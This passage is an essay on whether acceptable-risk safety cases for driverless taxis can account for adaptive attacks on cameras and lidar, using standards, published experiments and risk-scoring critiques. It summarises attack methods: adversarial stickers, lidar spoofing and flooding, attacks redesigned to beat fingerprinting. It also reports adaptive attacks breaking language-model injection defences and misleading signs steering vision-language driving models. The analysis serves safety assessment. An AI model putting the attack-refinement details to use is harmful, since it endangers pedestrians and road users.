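# Whether acceptable-risk safety arguments can hold against adaptive attackers on vehicle perception

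## What a safety case claims and how an attacker changes it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The developer of a driverless vehicle writes one to justify putting the vehicle on public roads with nobody at the wheel, and an assessor, who should be independent of the developer, decides whether the argument holds. Most of the evidence concerns hazards that nobody intends, such as failed chips, software mistakes, rain, glare, or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. But an attacker who tries to fool the vehicle's cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses) can choose the place and the moment, and can try something else once the developer has fixed the first weakness.

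### Residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied all protective measures. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, attribute part of this risk to the open road, where developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet, so they can reduce the risk but never remove it.

Engineers normally treat risk as a combination of two things, the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the definitions in three standards that apply to automated vehicles (ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600), and all three use this pair. Neither half is enough alone. Severity alone would rule out every car ever built, since any of them can kill. Probability alone would rank a scraped bumper above a fatal crash, because scrapes are commoner.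 In the simplest version an engineer lists the ways in which harm can arise, multiplies the probability p of each by its severity s, and adds the products:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

For a component that wears out, p comes from bench tests and repair records. The sum can include an attack only if someone can estimate its p, and much of the difficulty with attackers comes from having to make that estimate.

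The developer must then argue that R is small enough, and the standards leave much of that judgement open. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, as quoted by Koopman and Widen, define unreasonable risk as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". UL 4600 leaves the developer to define what "safe" means for its vehicle in the safety case. The developer therefore needs an acceptance criterion, a rule that says how much residual risk is acceptable. ISO (2022) lists several forms, including a maximum number of incidents per hour, one accident per a number of kilometres derived from traffic statistics, and reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable. The developer pairs the criterion with a validation target, a testable value such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a set number of hours.

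### Faults, performance limits and the place of attacks

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different causes of accidents. ISO 26262, whose terms appear in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. These may be random hardware failures, such as a failed memory cell, or systematic ones, such as a software bug present in every copy of the vehicle. The standard assumes that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as designed.

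That assumption is weak for a vehicle that has to interpret its surroundings. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers cite as ISO 21448, therefore covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the specification left something out or the sensors and algorithms reached their limits. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. ISO calls the circumstances that set off such an error a triggering condition.

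Both standards treat these causes as occurring with some frequency, though ISO 26262 does so less directly for systematic failures. Random hardware failures follow a probability distribution, but a vendor's guide, *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, points out that the standard does not discuss a probability of occurrence for systematic ones. Frequency still enters when the developer rates each hazard by its severity, by exposure (how much time the vehicle spends in situations where the failure would hurt someone) and by controllability (whether the people involved could still avoid the harm). Koopman and Widen regard controllability as potentially problematic for a vehicle with no driver. In ISO 21448, frequency enters through the triggering conditions, since an incident rate per hour depends on how often the vehicle encounters them.

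Deliberate harm mostly falls outside both documents. The scope of ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, and its definition of misuse excludes using the system to cause harm. A table in the introduction assigns attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The table assigns the effects of the vehicle's surroundings, including other road users and passive infrastructure, to ISO 21448.

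A sticker on a stop sign fits awkwardly into either row. It changes passive infrastructure, which points to ISO 21448. But someone put it there to exploit a weakness in the vehicle, which points to ISO/SAE 21434, even though that person never touched the vehicle's computers or networks. Two teams in one company could each follow their own standard carefully and assume that the other had dealt with the sticker.

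### From sensor to braking decision

Perception means the sensors and software that turn camera, lidar and radar signals into a list of objects, signs and free road. A car approaching a stop sign processes it roughly as follows. The camera captures images many times a second, and a detector, usually a neural network trained on labelled images, draws a box around the sign and labels it. The lidar produces a cloud of points, which other software groups into solid objects. A fusion stage combines the camera and lidar results, and a tracker follows each object from frame to frame and drops detections that appear only briefly. The planner then predicts from this list how other road users will move and triggers braking.

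An error can enter at any link. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into an articulated bus, the kind with a pivot in the middle, while following it. The robotaxi had detected the back half of the bus, but its tracking system ignored that half in favour of the front.

Most perception errors do no harm. Missing a car far down the road, for example, is usually benign. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines the errors that are dangerous. Let T(x) be the correct perception output for input x, and let C(x) be the output of the component that actually does the job. A misperception is any input for which C(x) differs from T(x). A hazardous misperception combines a driving scenario in which the wrong manoeuvre would cause a crash with a pattern of errors, often spread over many frames, that leads the vehicle to make that manoeuvre. In the paper's example,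 a car waiting to turn left fails to detect an oncoming vehicle over several frames and turns into its path.

From this they build a safety case whose claims are upper bounds on probabilities. With S for the scenario and M for the pattern of errors, the core of the calculation in simplified form is:

P(crash) = P(S) × P(M given S) × P(crash given S and M)

The method appeals to developers because each factor is far easier to measure than the overall crash rate. It treats driving as a random process in which each frame the vehicle might encounter in its operating area has a probability. This is a reasonable model for accidents, but an attacker chooses frames instead of drawing them from that distribution, and can create one that the fleet would not otherwise have encountered in its lifetime.

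### Attacks on perception

A perception attack is a deliberate change to the scene or the sensor signal that makes perception report something false or miss something real.

Neural networks are highly nonlinear, as Nolte and colleagues explain, so a slight change to the input can change the output a great deal. The best-known family of attacks exploits this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to produce such a change. In the standard formulation, the attacker looks for an alteration δ, no larger than some limit ε, for which C(x + δ) differs from T(x). An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which alterations push the output furthest in the wrong direction, while one without a copy can submit many variants and keep the ones that help.

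An attacker on a real road cannot edit the pixels inside someone else's camera, but can fix a printed patch to a sign, a vehicle or the road surface for the camera to photograph. The patch has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light, so the attacker optimises its pattern over a large set of simulated views and accepts that it will fail in some of them.

Sensor spoofing feeds false signals to the sensor without changing the objects in the scene. A device beside the road can fire laser pulses timed to look like echoes from an obstacle that does not exist, or can interfere with the echoes from a real one. Radar can be spoofed in the same way with radio waves. A phantom obstacle can make the vehicle brake or stop, and a stopped vehicle can cause problems of its own. According to Koopman and Widen, San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis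 interfering with their work, a count that later rose to 74, and vehicles that had immobilised themselves contributed to the problem.

The claims in a safety case are harder to argue for when the attacker is adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows the defence, or learns about it by trying, and designs the attack to defeat it. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blurs each image slightly before the detector sees it, and finds that last year's stickers stop working. The result is sound evidence about those stickers, but an adaptive attacker includes the blur in the simulation used to design the attack and computes a new pattern that survives it. Weather does not change in response to a better fog filter.

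Averages are a poor guide here for the same reason. One of the sample claims that Salay and colleagues take from earlier work is that the object detector YOLOv3 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. That figure is a useful starting point for estimating accidental risk, but the risk from an attacker depends on whether they can reproduce any of the other 13% of images at a junction they choose.

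### A fleet of 5,000 taxis

The arguments are easier to compare with a single example, an invented fleet of 5,000 driverless taxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year, or 250 million miles in total. The benchmark for human driving is rounded to 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would be involved in 3 deaths a year.

The benchmark is slightly above the current American figures from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives the full-year rates, and its *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half* gives the latest half-year figures, including an estimated 16,750 deaths.

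| Basis | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths over 250 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Round benchmark | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| NHTSA, 2024 | 1.19 | 2.98 |
| NHTSA, 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 2.75 |
| NHTSA, first half of 2026 (estimate) | 1.02 | 2.55 |

The last row probably understates the full-year figure, since the rate for 2025 was 1.05 in the first half and 1.10 for the whole year. A larger problem is that the national rate includes rural highways, motorcycles and drunk drivers, while taxis mostly work in cities. Koopman and Widen count the lack of a comparable human baseline among the main problems with judging automated vehicles this way. The figure of 3 deaths is useful for illustrating the arithmetic, but it should not be used to decide whether a real fleet is safe enough.

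The fleet faces three attacks. In the first, someone puts a printed sticker on a stop sign so that the camera's detector no longer recognises it. In the second, a roadside device falsifies lidar returns. In the third, someone unscrews the stop sign and takes it away. Removal is a borderline perception attack, because a perception system that then reports no sign is correct. The example includes it because it takes a spanner and no knowledge of neural networks, and because it works against human drivers too. Anyone who rejects the taxis because of the sticker attack also has to account for sign removal.

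An example with invented numbers shows how the sticker changes the formula above. Suppose a taxi approaches a stop sign with crossing traffic once every ten miles, perception accidentally misses the sign once in 5 million approaches, and one miss in ten ends in a crash. If the fleet makes 25 million of these approaches a year, it will have about 5 accidental misses a year and a crash about every two years. Now suppose someone puts a sticker that works half the time on one sign. One in twenty approaches to that sign ends in a crash, so twenty approaches produce as many expected crashes as accidental misses cause across the whole fleet in two years. The original estimate of one miss in 5 million was correct for the conditions it described. Experiments are needed to measure how well real stickers and spoofing devices work.

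### Four tests of an assessable claim

An assessable claim is one that an independent assessor could find false from evidence available before the vehicle's release. ISO 26262 uses the word assessment more narrowly, for an examination of whether a system achieves the objectives of that standard. An assessor who faces a claim about attackers gets little help from those objectives and needs other tests. Four are enough for the arguments about the taxi fleet:

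1. Refutation: the authors of the claim state what result would show it to be false. "Perception is robust to stickers" fails, because nobody can contradict it until the authors say which stickers they mean, how large, and how many missed signs would count against them.
2. Timing: the assessor can have the evidence before release.
3. Agreement: two competent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. A claim that rests on one expert's feeling that an attack is unlikely does badly here.
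4. Lapse: the claim survives the publication of a new attack, or its authors state in advance what would end it.

The timing test is hard to meet even for ordinary accidents. To show with 95% confidence that a death rate is no higher than 1.2 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death, assuming that deaths occur independently at a constant rate. That would take all 5,000 taxis a year, and they could only do it after release. Developers therefore rely on smaller claims, like those Salay and colleagues propose, that they can test in advance. A safety case for attacks can fairly be expected to include component claims that someone can check, but not a direct count of deaths, which developers can't supply before release even for accidents.

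The lapse test has a counterpart in good practice for accidental risk. Nolte and colleagues argue that if evidence from the road undermines an assumption made during development, and the developer has underestimated the risk as a result, the developer must re-evaluate the system, send out the necessary updates and, in severe cases, ground the fleet until the problem is under control. Evidence of accidental risk tends to build up over months of driving, but a published attack can undermine an assumption in an afternoon, on every vehicle that runs the same software. The developer therefore needs to decide beforehand which publications would count as undermining an assumption and what the fleet would do during the repair.

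## Finding out what attacks on vehicle perception achieve

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018) is probably the best-known experiment on fooling a driverless car. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which made a neural network classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The stickers worked in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The team designed the stickers with full access to the network. They also cropped each picture to the sign, so the network did not have to find it in a street scene, and no vehicle steered or braked based on the network's output.

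A safety case has to distinguish wrong labels, wrong plans and crashes. A wrong label is an error in the perception system's output, such as a missed sign or a phantom car. A wrong plan is a dangerous manoeuvre that the planner chooses because of that error. A crash may follow if nothing corrects the plan in time. The 2018 experiment measured wrong labels.

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2025), a survey of sensor attacks, represents each attack as a series of steps from sensor to accident, with conditions for getting from one step to the next. An attack that hides an object from lidar leads to a collision only if the vehicle relies mainly on lidar when it combines its sensors, and if the object stays hidden almost continuously while the vehicle is close to it. An attack can fail at any of these conditions, and most researchers stop measuring before the last one. In *Achieving the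 Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) complain that some researchers count any misclassification as a success while others count evading a popular defence, and that researchers rarely establish whether the vehicle would then do anything dangerous.

### Traffic signs and production cars

A year after the sticker attack, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently misled a commercial system in real driving conditions. The team had no access to the model inside the car.

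Results from one car are weak evidence for a general claim. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published methods for hiding signs (RP2, SIB and FTE) on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They could not inspect the cars' software, so they designed each printed sticker against a public detector and relied on transfer, where a pattern designed to fool one network also fools another. Each car approached a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from about 50 metres away, at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park in bright sunshine. The team ran every combination of car, sign, method and public detector three times.

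Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on every run and two succeeded on every run, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between research models. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised the speed-limit sign when the team attacked that sign with the same methods.

| Method | Transfer rate in its original paper | Successful combinations on production cars | Average hiding rate per frame, attacker has the network | Estimated success if the car remembers signs |
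|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The published transfer rates were a poor guide to how the attacks performed on the four cars. FTE had the highest rate but failed on all four, while RP2, from Eykholt's group, had the lowest and hid the stop sign from one car every time. Some of this mismatch may have arisen because Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks from the papers, as none of the three teams had released their code.

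They suspect that the cars' memory explains much of the failure. In a separate test, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. An attack meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore fails if the car detects the sign even once on the approach. Making the car see a sign that does not exist is easier, because the attacker only has to fool the car once.

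Suppose the car has m separate chances to recognise and store the sign, and the attack beats each one with probability x. In simplified form, the estimates that Wang and colleagues derive are:

P(real sign stays hidden) = xᵐ

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the fake sign 97% of the time. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both. The last column of the table comes from the full version of the first formula, which uses a different x for each stretch of road.

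The formula treats the chances as independent, and they probably aren't. A sticker that defeats the detector at 20 metres is likely to defeat it at 18 as well, and if so, the real success rate for hiding is higher than the product. Memory also can't be the whole explanation, because all six stop-sign attacks failed on the one car that no longer retained the sign after 20 seconds, while two of them worked on the car with the long memory.

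Wang and colleagues estimate that their results generalise to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, one of which was included only to keep the tested cars anonymous, so "at least" looks too strong. They also judged success by the dashboard display and have no data on braking, so even the two successful attacks are only known to have produced wrong labels.

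The results change the estimated crash rate for the fleet of taxis. In the earlier example, a sticker worked half the time and one miss in ten ended in a crash, so a crash came about once in 20 approaches to the sign. If a car instead gets five chances to see the sign and the sticker works on each one half the time, the sticker hides the sign on only one approach in 32, and a crash comes about once in 320 approaches. If the taxis resemble the vulnerable production car, where the successful stickers worked on every run, a crash comes about once in ten approaches. The average of 6.67% describes neither fleet, so a developer has to test its own software to learn which kind of car it has built.

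### Hiding objects from lidar and inventing them

Spoofing a lidar takes a laser and optics, and for years researchers tried it almost entirely on one model, the Velodyne VLP-16. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes the early attacks. Petit and colleagues created false points by relaying a lidar's own pulses back to it. Shin and colleagues then learned to place such points where they wanted, even very close to the victim vehicle. By 2020 the best devices could inject about 200 points, and attackers had to find a pattern of those points that would trigger the detector.

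Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, extended the test to nine lidars. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16 from up to 10 metres away. A real car just ahead produces about 2,000 points, so they could reproduce the shape of a car or a person without exploiting any weakness in the detector.

Of the seven lidars with tabulated injection results, only the older VLP-16 let the attacker choose what shape the injected points formed. To place a point precisely, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire, and most newer models vary that timing at random so that neighbouring lidars do not interfere with each other. The Hesai XT32 instead appears to mark its own pulses by the interval between them, a technique called pulse fingerprinting.

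The team then simulated a false car up to 14 metres ahead and tested five detector designs on it. Depending on the design, the detectors reported the car in 80 to 100% of cases without random timing, and in 16 to 34% on average with it. But across five versions of one design, each trained on different data, the attack's average success rate under random timing ranged from 10% to 100%. A measurement of resistance to spoofing therefore applies only to the trained network that was tested, and a developer who retrains the network has to measure again.

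Attacks that hide objects were easier to generalise. The attacker floods the lidar with so many pulses that the real echoes get lost, and doesn't need to know when the lidar fires. In an outdoor test, this made five real cars disappear for more than ten seconds from the detector in Apollo, an open driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Two of the newer lidars lost about 100 points or fewer. Fingerprinting protected the XT32. The other, an Ouster OS1-32, works at an unusual wavelength for which the team had no matching laser, but an attacker could buy one.

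All of this happened at short range, mostly with stationary equipment. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a private road. A roadside device located the lidar on an approaching car from about 110 metres away and kept the laser on it. A person drove the car at 10 to 60 km/h, and a pedestrian stood two metres from the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detector 100% of the time beyond 30 metres and 96% between 20 and 30 metres. Without the attack, the same detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres.

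A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake to a stop, plus the distance it covers during the reaction time. A vehicle that first detects the pedestrian at 20 metres therefore has no distance left for reaction.

Sato and colleagues call their equipment costly, though they see no major technical obstacle to using it on a public road. Mirror-like surfaces could in principle be cheaper. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes attacks that use them to add or hide objects without a laser or electronics. In tests on Autoware, an open-source driving system, the mirrors disrupted object detection, corrupted the map of free road space, and triggered hazardous driving behaviour. The main cost of sign stickers is printing, and Wang and colleagues class them as low-cost too.

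### From a missed object to a crash

In the roadside study, Sato and colleagues also tested a small development vehicle driven by Autoware software, with an older-generation lidar and an inflatable mock car in its path. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of the mock car. Under attack, it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it. In another run, they projected a phantom wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there throughout the attack.

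| Experiment | What the attacker knew | Speed | Furthest outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, sign stickers | The whole network | Moving car | Wrong label | 84.8% of frames |
| Wang and colleagues, hidden signs | Public detectors only | 5 mph | Wrong label | 2 of 30 combinations |
| Sato and colleagues, hidden pedestrian | Nothing about the lidar's timing | 60 km/h | Wrong label | At least 96%, down to 20 m |
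| Sato and colleagues, phantom wall | The lidar's scan pattern | 15 km/h | Wrong plan | Vehicle stopped |
| Sato and colleagues, hidden mock car | Nothing about the lidar's timing | 5 km/h | Crash | Vehicle hit the mock car |

The 96% figure and the crash come from separate experiments, which used different lidars and detectors and very different speeds. Sato and colleagues limited the crash test to 5 km/h to protect the facilities, and they argue that a crash is very likely feasible at higher speeds. That inference seems reasonable for a vehicle like the one they tested. It is weaker for a commercial robotaxi, which may have several lidars, cameras and radar, and they acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. They doubt that extra sensors would be enough, because an attacker could run several devices at once and other researchers have fooled cameras and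 radar too.

In terms of Salay and colleagues' formula, most attack papers measure the probability of an error pattern in a scenario the attacker has set up. The mock-car test shows that the next factor, the probability of a crash given that pattern, can be high for one simple vehicle at walking pace, but it does not measure that probability for a taxi.

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers, that a weakness in a camera-based vehicle's perception usually affects planning and control too, because they act on perception's output with little oversight. The sign tests suggest that this depends on the error. Memory in the production cars probably weakened some attacks that hide signs, but by the same logic it would strengthen attacks that make a car detect signs that aren't there. An assessor who is told that "the system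 filters out momentary errors" should ask for results on both kinds of attack.

The damping may matter less in newer designs. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe a trend towards models that turn camera images directly into driving commands, including vision-language models, which process text as well as pictures. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked such models with signs carrying misleading instructions, using an automatic search to find wording that worked. Their targets included a driving model and a real robotic vehicle. When a model outputs commands directly, there may be no separate list of objects on which a tracker or a sign memory could catch a mistake before it affects the plan. A wrong command need not cause a crash if other software can overrule it.

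### What adaptation does to defences

Researchers on image classifiers learned early that a defence can pass its designers' tests and still fail. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, which an attacker with a copy of the network uses to calculate how to alter an image. The three researchers got round this, for instance by substituting a smooth approximation for the part that spoiled the gradient, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke another 13 defences, whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers but had not done so thoroughly enough.

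The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences meant to stop users or hidden text from making a model misbehave. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Those percentages do not apply to vehicles. An attacker on a language model can try thousands of texts and read every reply, and each text reaches the model exactly as written. Someone attacking a driverless taxi gets a few tries each time it passes, sees only how it moves, and needs an attack that still works after printing, at a distance and in sunlight. Buying a car with the same software or getting a leaked copy of the network would remove part of that handicap. The lesson about testing still applies, as in the earlier blur filter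 example.

It also applies to the 28 failed combinations on production cars. Wang and colleagues used existing methods, and nobody had redesigned the stickers for cars that keep detected signs in memory. An attacker could use their formula to find where to improve a sticker, since a sticker fails if it is weak at any one distance. In their measurements, RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so an adaptive attacker would start by improving it at the shorter range.

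Lidar provides a more complete example of adaptation in driving perception. In the nine-lidar study, Sato and colleagues found that fingerprinting as strong as the XT32's cut the success of hiding attacks by 63% on average. For the roadside study, Sato and colleagues redesigned the attack to overcome fingerprinting. In bench tests on two lidars with fingerprinting, the old attack had removed at most about 20% of the points, while the new one removed 100% from one lidar and 96% from the other, within a window wide enough to hide a pedestrian.

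Fingerprinting still made attacks harder. The new attack needs partial knowledge of the lidar's timing and an extra receiver to pick up the lidar's pulses. It also weakens over wider angles, and against the XT32 it removed 96% of points across 20 degrees but only 38% across 60 degrees.

The driving results for the redesigned attack need more care. At 60 km/h it hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres. Closer in, the detector was already performing badly with no attack at all:

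| Distance to pedestrian | Missed under attack | Missed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50 m | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 50% | 51% |

The attack made no visible difference at 20 to 30 metres. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a receiver that sometimes missed the lidar's pulses, and they describe ways to fix it. Until someone fixes it, the bench result is much better evidence against fingerprinting than the driving result.

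The manufacturer could respond with stronger fingerprinting, but physics and eye safety limit how strong it can be, while the attacker here can keep adding equipment. More pulses per measurement mean more laser power, which can harm people's eyes, and a lidar that uses power for authentication has a shorter range.

Other defences rest on assumptions about what the attacker can build. The 2020 work on robust lidar perception proposed defences when spoofers could inject about 200 points. After injecting more than 6,000, Sato and colleagues warned that defences that assume a spoofer cannot imitate a real object may no longer work. Such a defence can fail without any flaw in its logic, because attackers have become more capable than it assumed. A safety case that relies on this kind of assumption should state how many points it assumes a spoofer can inject, so that an assessor can see when attackers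 have exceeded that number.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) concludes from earlier tests that existing measures do not prevent serious failures, such as missed pedestrians, under flooding attacks. Once the lidar has turned its signal into points, the false points look statistically the same as the real ones, so the paper proposes reconstructing the scene from the earlier, fuller record of returning light. This method would still need testing against an attacker who shapes the pulses to mislead the reconstruction.

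The same applies to defences for localisation, which is how a vehicle works out where it is. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses false lidar points to make a vehicle misjudge its position. Older attacks of this kind often failed in cities and indoors, where lidar can locate the vehicle from many real features. The new attack changes its false points over time to succeed there. The paper also proposes a defence that compares the lidar's estimate with motion sensors inside the vehicle, which a laser cannot reach, and reports that it detects the attack accurately. An adaptive attacker would presumably try to shift the estimated position slowly enough to stay within the motion sensors' normal error, so the developer would need to know how much drift that error could hide.

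There is no shortage of proposals. Among the 64 recent papers on autonomous systems in the survey by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, 32 concern defences and 17 concern attacks. Curran and colleagues find the evaluation thinner than the numbers suggest, with defences often tested as an afterthought and seldom open to proof. (Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, are the exception, within the limits they state.)

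A developer could also settle for detecting an attack. Flooding leaves a distinctive random pattern, and Sato and colleagues think software could detect it fairly easily and slow the vehicle down. That would probably prevent many collisions with hidden pedestrians. But anyone with the right laser could then slow or stop a taxi wherever they chose, much as with the phantom wall, so a safety case that relies on this response has to include the risk from vehicles halted in traffic.

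## Deciding whether the chance of an attack can be stated as a probability

In the experiments on signs and lidars, the attack was certain to happen because the researchers carried it out themselves. A developer who wants to add attacks to the sum of risks also has to say how often somebody else will try. The calculation splits into three factors:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt) × P(harm given success)

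An attempt succeeds if perception makes the error that the attacker wanted. A developer can measure the chance of success for a specific attack on a specific software version, as Wang and colleagues did with stickers on four production cars. The developer can also estimate the chance that the error leads to harm. A taxi that has missed a stop sign is in the same danger whether glare or a sticker caused the miss, so the same simulations and traffic counts can be used for both. The traffic counts must come from the kind of junction an attacker would choose, which is probably busier than average.

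The chance of an attempt is much harder to estimate. A workshop report on terrorism from IRGC (2018), a body that studies how institutions govern risk, makes the same distinction. Analysts can assess the consequences of an attack with the methods they use for accidents. But the possible combinations of attackers, places and methods are almost infinite, and only one or a few may ever occur.

### A one-in-a-billion scene

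Suppose a particular pattern of dirt and shadow on a stop sign makes the taxis miss it, and the pattern arises by chance in one of every billion encounters with a stop sign. At two signs per mile, the fleet of 5,000 taxis encounters 500 million stop signs a year, so the pattern causes about 0.5 misses a year. Then someone prints the pattern and attaches it to one sign that the taxis pass 100 times a day. If it works every time and nobody takes it down, it causes 36,500 misses a year, 73,000 times as many as chance did.

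According to the fleet's earlier figures, one encounter in twenty has crossing traffic, and one in ten misses with crossing traffic ends in a crash, so 200 misses produce one crash on average. The pattern would cause a crash about once in 400 years if it appeared only by accident, while the printed copy would cause one after about two days.

Somebody would probably remove the sticker or reroute the taxis long before the year was over. But a sticker that stays up for just one week causes 700 misses, as many as the accidental pattern would cause in 1,400 years. Week-long attacks would have to happen at most once in 1,400 years across the whole fleet to add no more misses than the accidental pattern does. A developer who includes the attack in the sum has to defend an estimate of this kind.

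### Ladkin's levels

Ladkin's *The Notion of Security Risk* describes the same effect in a residual-current device, which cuts off the electricity when current leaks. If experience shows that the device malfunctions once a year, the safety analysis uses that frequency. But an intruder who gets in through a smart meter can reprogram the device to malfunction, and can do it again the day after somebody resets it, so that the hazard occurs daily.

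Ladkin concludes that engineers should not speak of the probability of an attack. He instead proposes five levels, from a vulnerability nobody knows about to an exploit (a working means of using the vulnerability) that somebody has already installed.

| Level | Ladkin's description | Example for the taxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody knows of the vulnerability | An undiscovered pattern would hide stop signs |
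| 2 | Somebody knows of it, but no exploit is known | Researchers know the detector is weak but have no sticker that works |
| 3 | An exploit exists | Somebody has a sticker that works |
| 4 | A way into the system also exists | Somebody has malicious software and a means of loading it |
| 5 | The exploit is in the system | The malicious software is in the taxis |

Until somebody has an exploit, the chance of harm stays at the level expected from accidents alone. After that, it depends on whether someone with motive and access decides to use the exploit. These social factors can change while the engineering stays the same. Ladkin asks what probability an engineer could give to an attacker having just quarrelled with a lover. He therefore defines security risk by the level a vulnerability has reached, the type of attack and the severity of the hazard. He calls this a "possibilistic" notion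 of risk because it describes what an attacker could do and leaves out how likely the attack is.

Levels 4 and 5 apply only to attacks that alter the system itself. Stickers and lasers act from outside it, so they can reach level 3 at most. One production car is at level 3 because stickers hid stop signs from it. The redesigned laser attack also put two lidars with fingerprinting at level 3, at least on the test bench.

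An assessor can partly check the level, because a published exploit shows that it is at least 3. But nobody can show that no private exploit exists, so a claim to be at level 2 can be false without outsiders knowing. The levels also distinguish poorly between attacks. Unscrewing a stop sign and building a specialised laser both count as level 3, because Ladkin treats the difficulty of developing an exploit as secondary to its existence. He suggests that classifying exploits by how hard they are to use would help, but he does not provide such a classification or say which level is acceptable.

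His point about social factors would also rule out putting a probability on road accidents. Quarrels, drink and bad temper contribute to many of them, yet insurers price the risk every year. They can do this because millions of drivers act more or less independently and ignore the weaknesses in a taxi's software. A few attackers who share instructions for making a sticker do not average out in the same way.

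### Braband on random causes and on scores

Braband (2017) argues in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* that targeted attacks do not occur randomly and that engineers cannot rely on past data because the threat may change as soon as a new vulnerability becomes known. He regards both the attack and the flaw it exploits as systematic causes. Software bugs are also systematic, but ordinary traffic triggers them at some rate, whereas an attacker chooses when and where to use a sticker.

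Security standards often replace probability with a "likelihood" on a scale such as very low to very high. Braband examines a draft industrial standard, IEC 62443-3-2, that went on to calculate with such scores. The analyst rates likelihood L and impact I from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, which gives a risk R. The draft then sets a target security level, from 0 to 4, where level 4 should withstand a skilled and highly motivated attacker with extensive resources:

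R = L × I

Target level = whole-number part of (R/4 − 1/4), with a maximum of 4

The divisor 4 stands for a tolerable risk, and the draft gave no justification for it. Braband mainly objects that the scores are ordinal, meaning they only rank things. A 4 is worse than a 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. The analyst could just as well label the steps A to E, and multiplying B by C would then be meaningless.

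Hypothetical scores for two attacks on the taxis show what can go wrong. The analyst can change the top step of the impact scale from 5 to 10. The new numbers are as legitimate as the old ones because the steps stay in the same order.

| Attack | Likelihood | Impact | Risk and target level | Risk and target level after renumbering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake stop sign causes sudden braking | 4 | 3 | 12, level 2 | 12, level 2 |
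| Laser hides a pedestrian | 2 | 5, then 10 | 10, level 2 | 20, level 4 |

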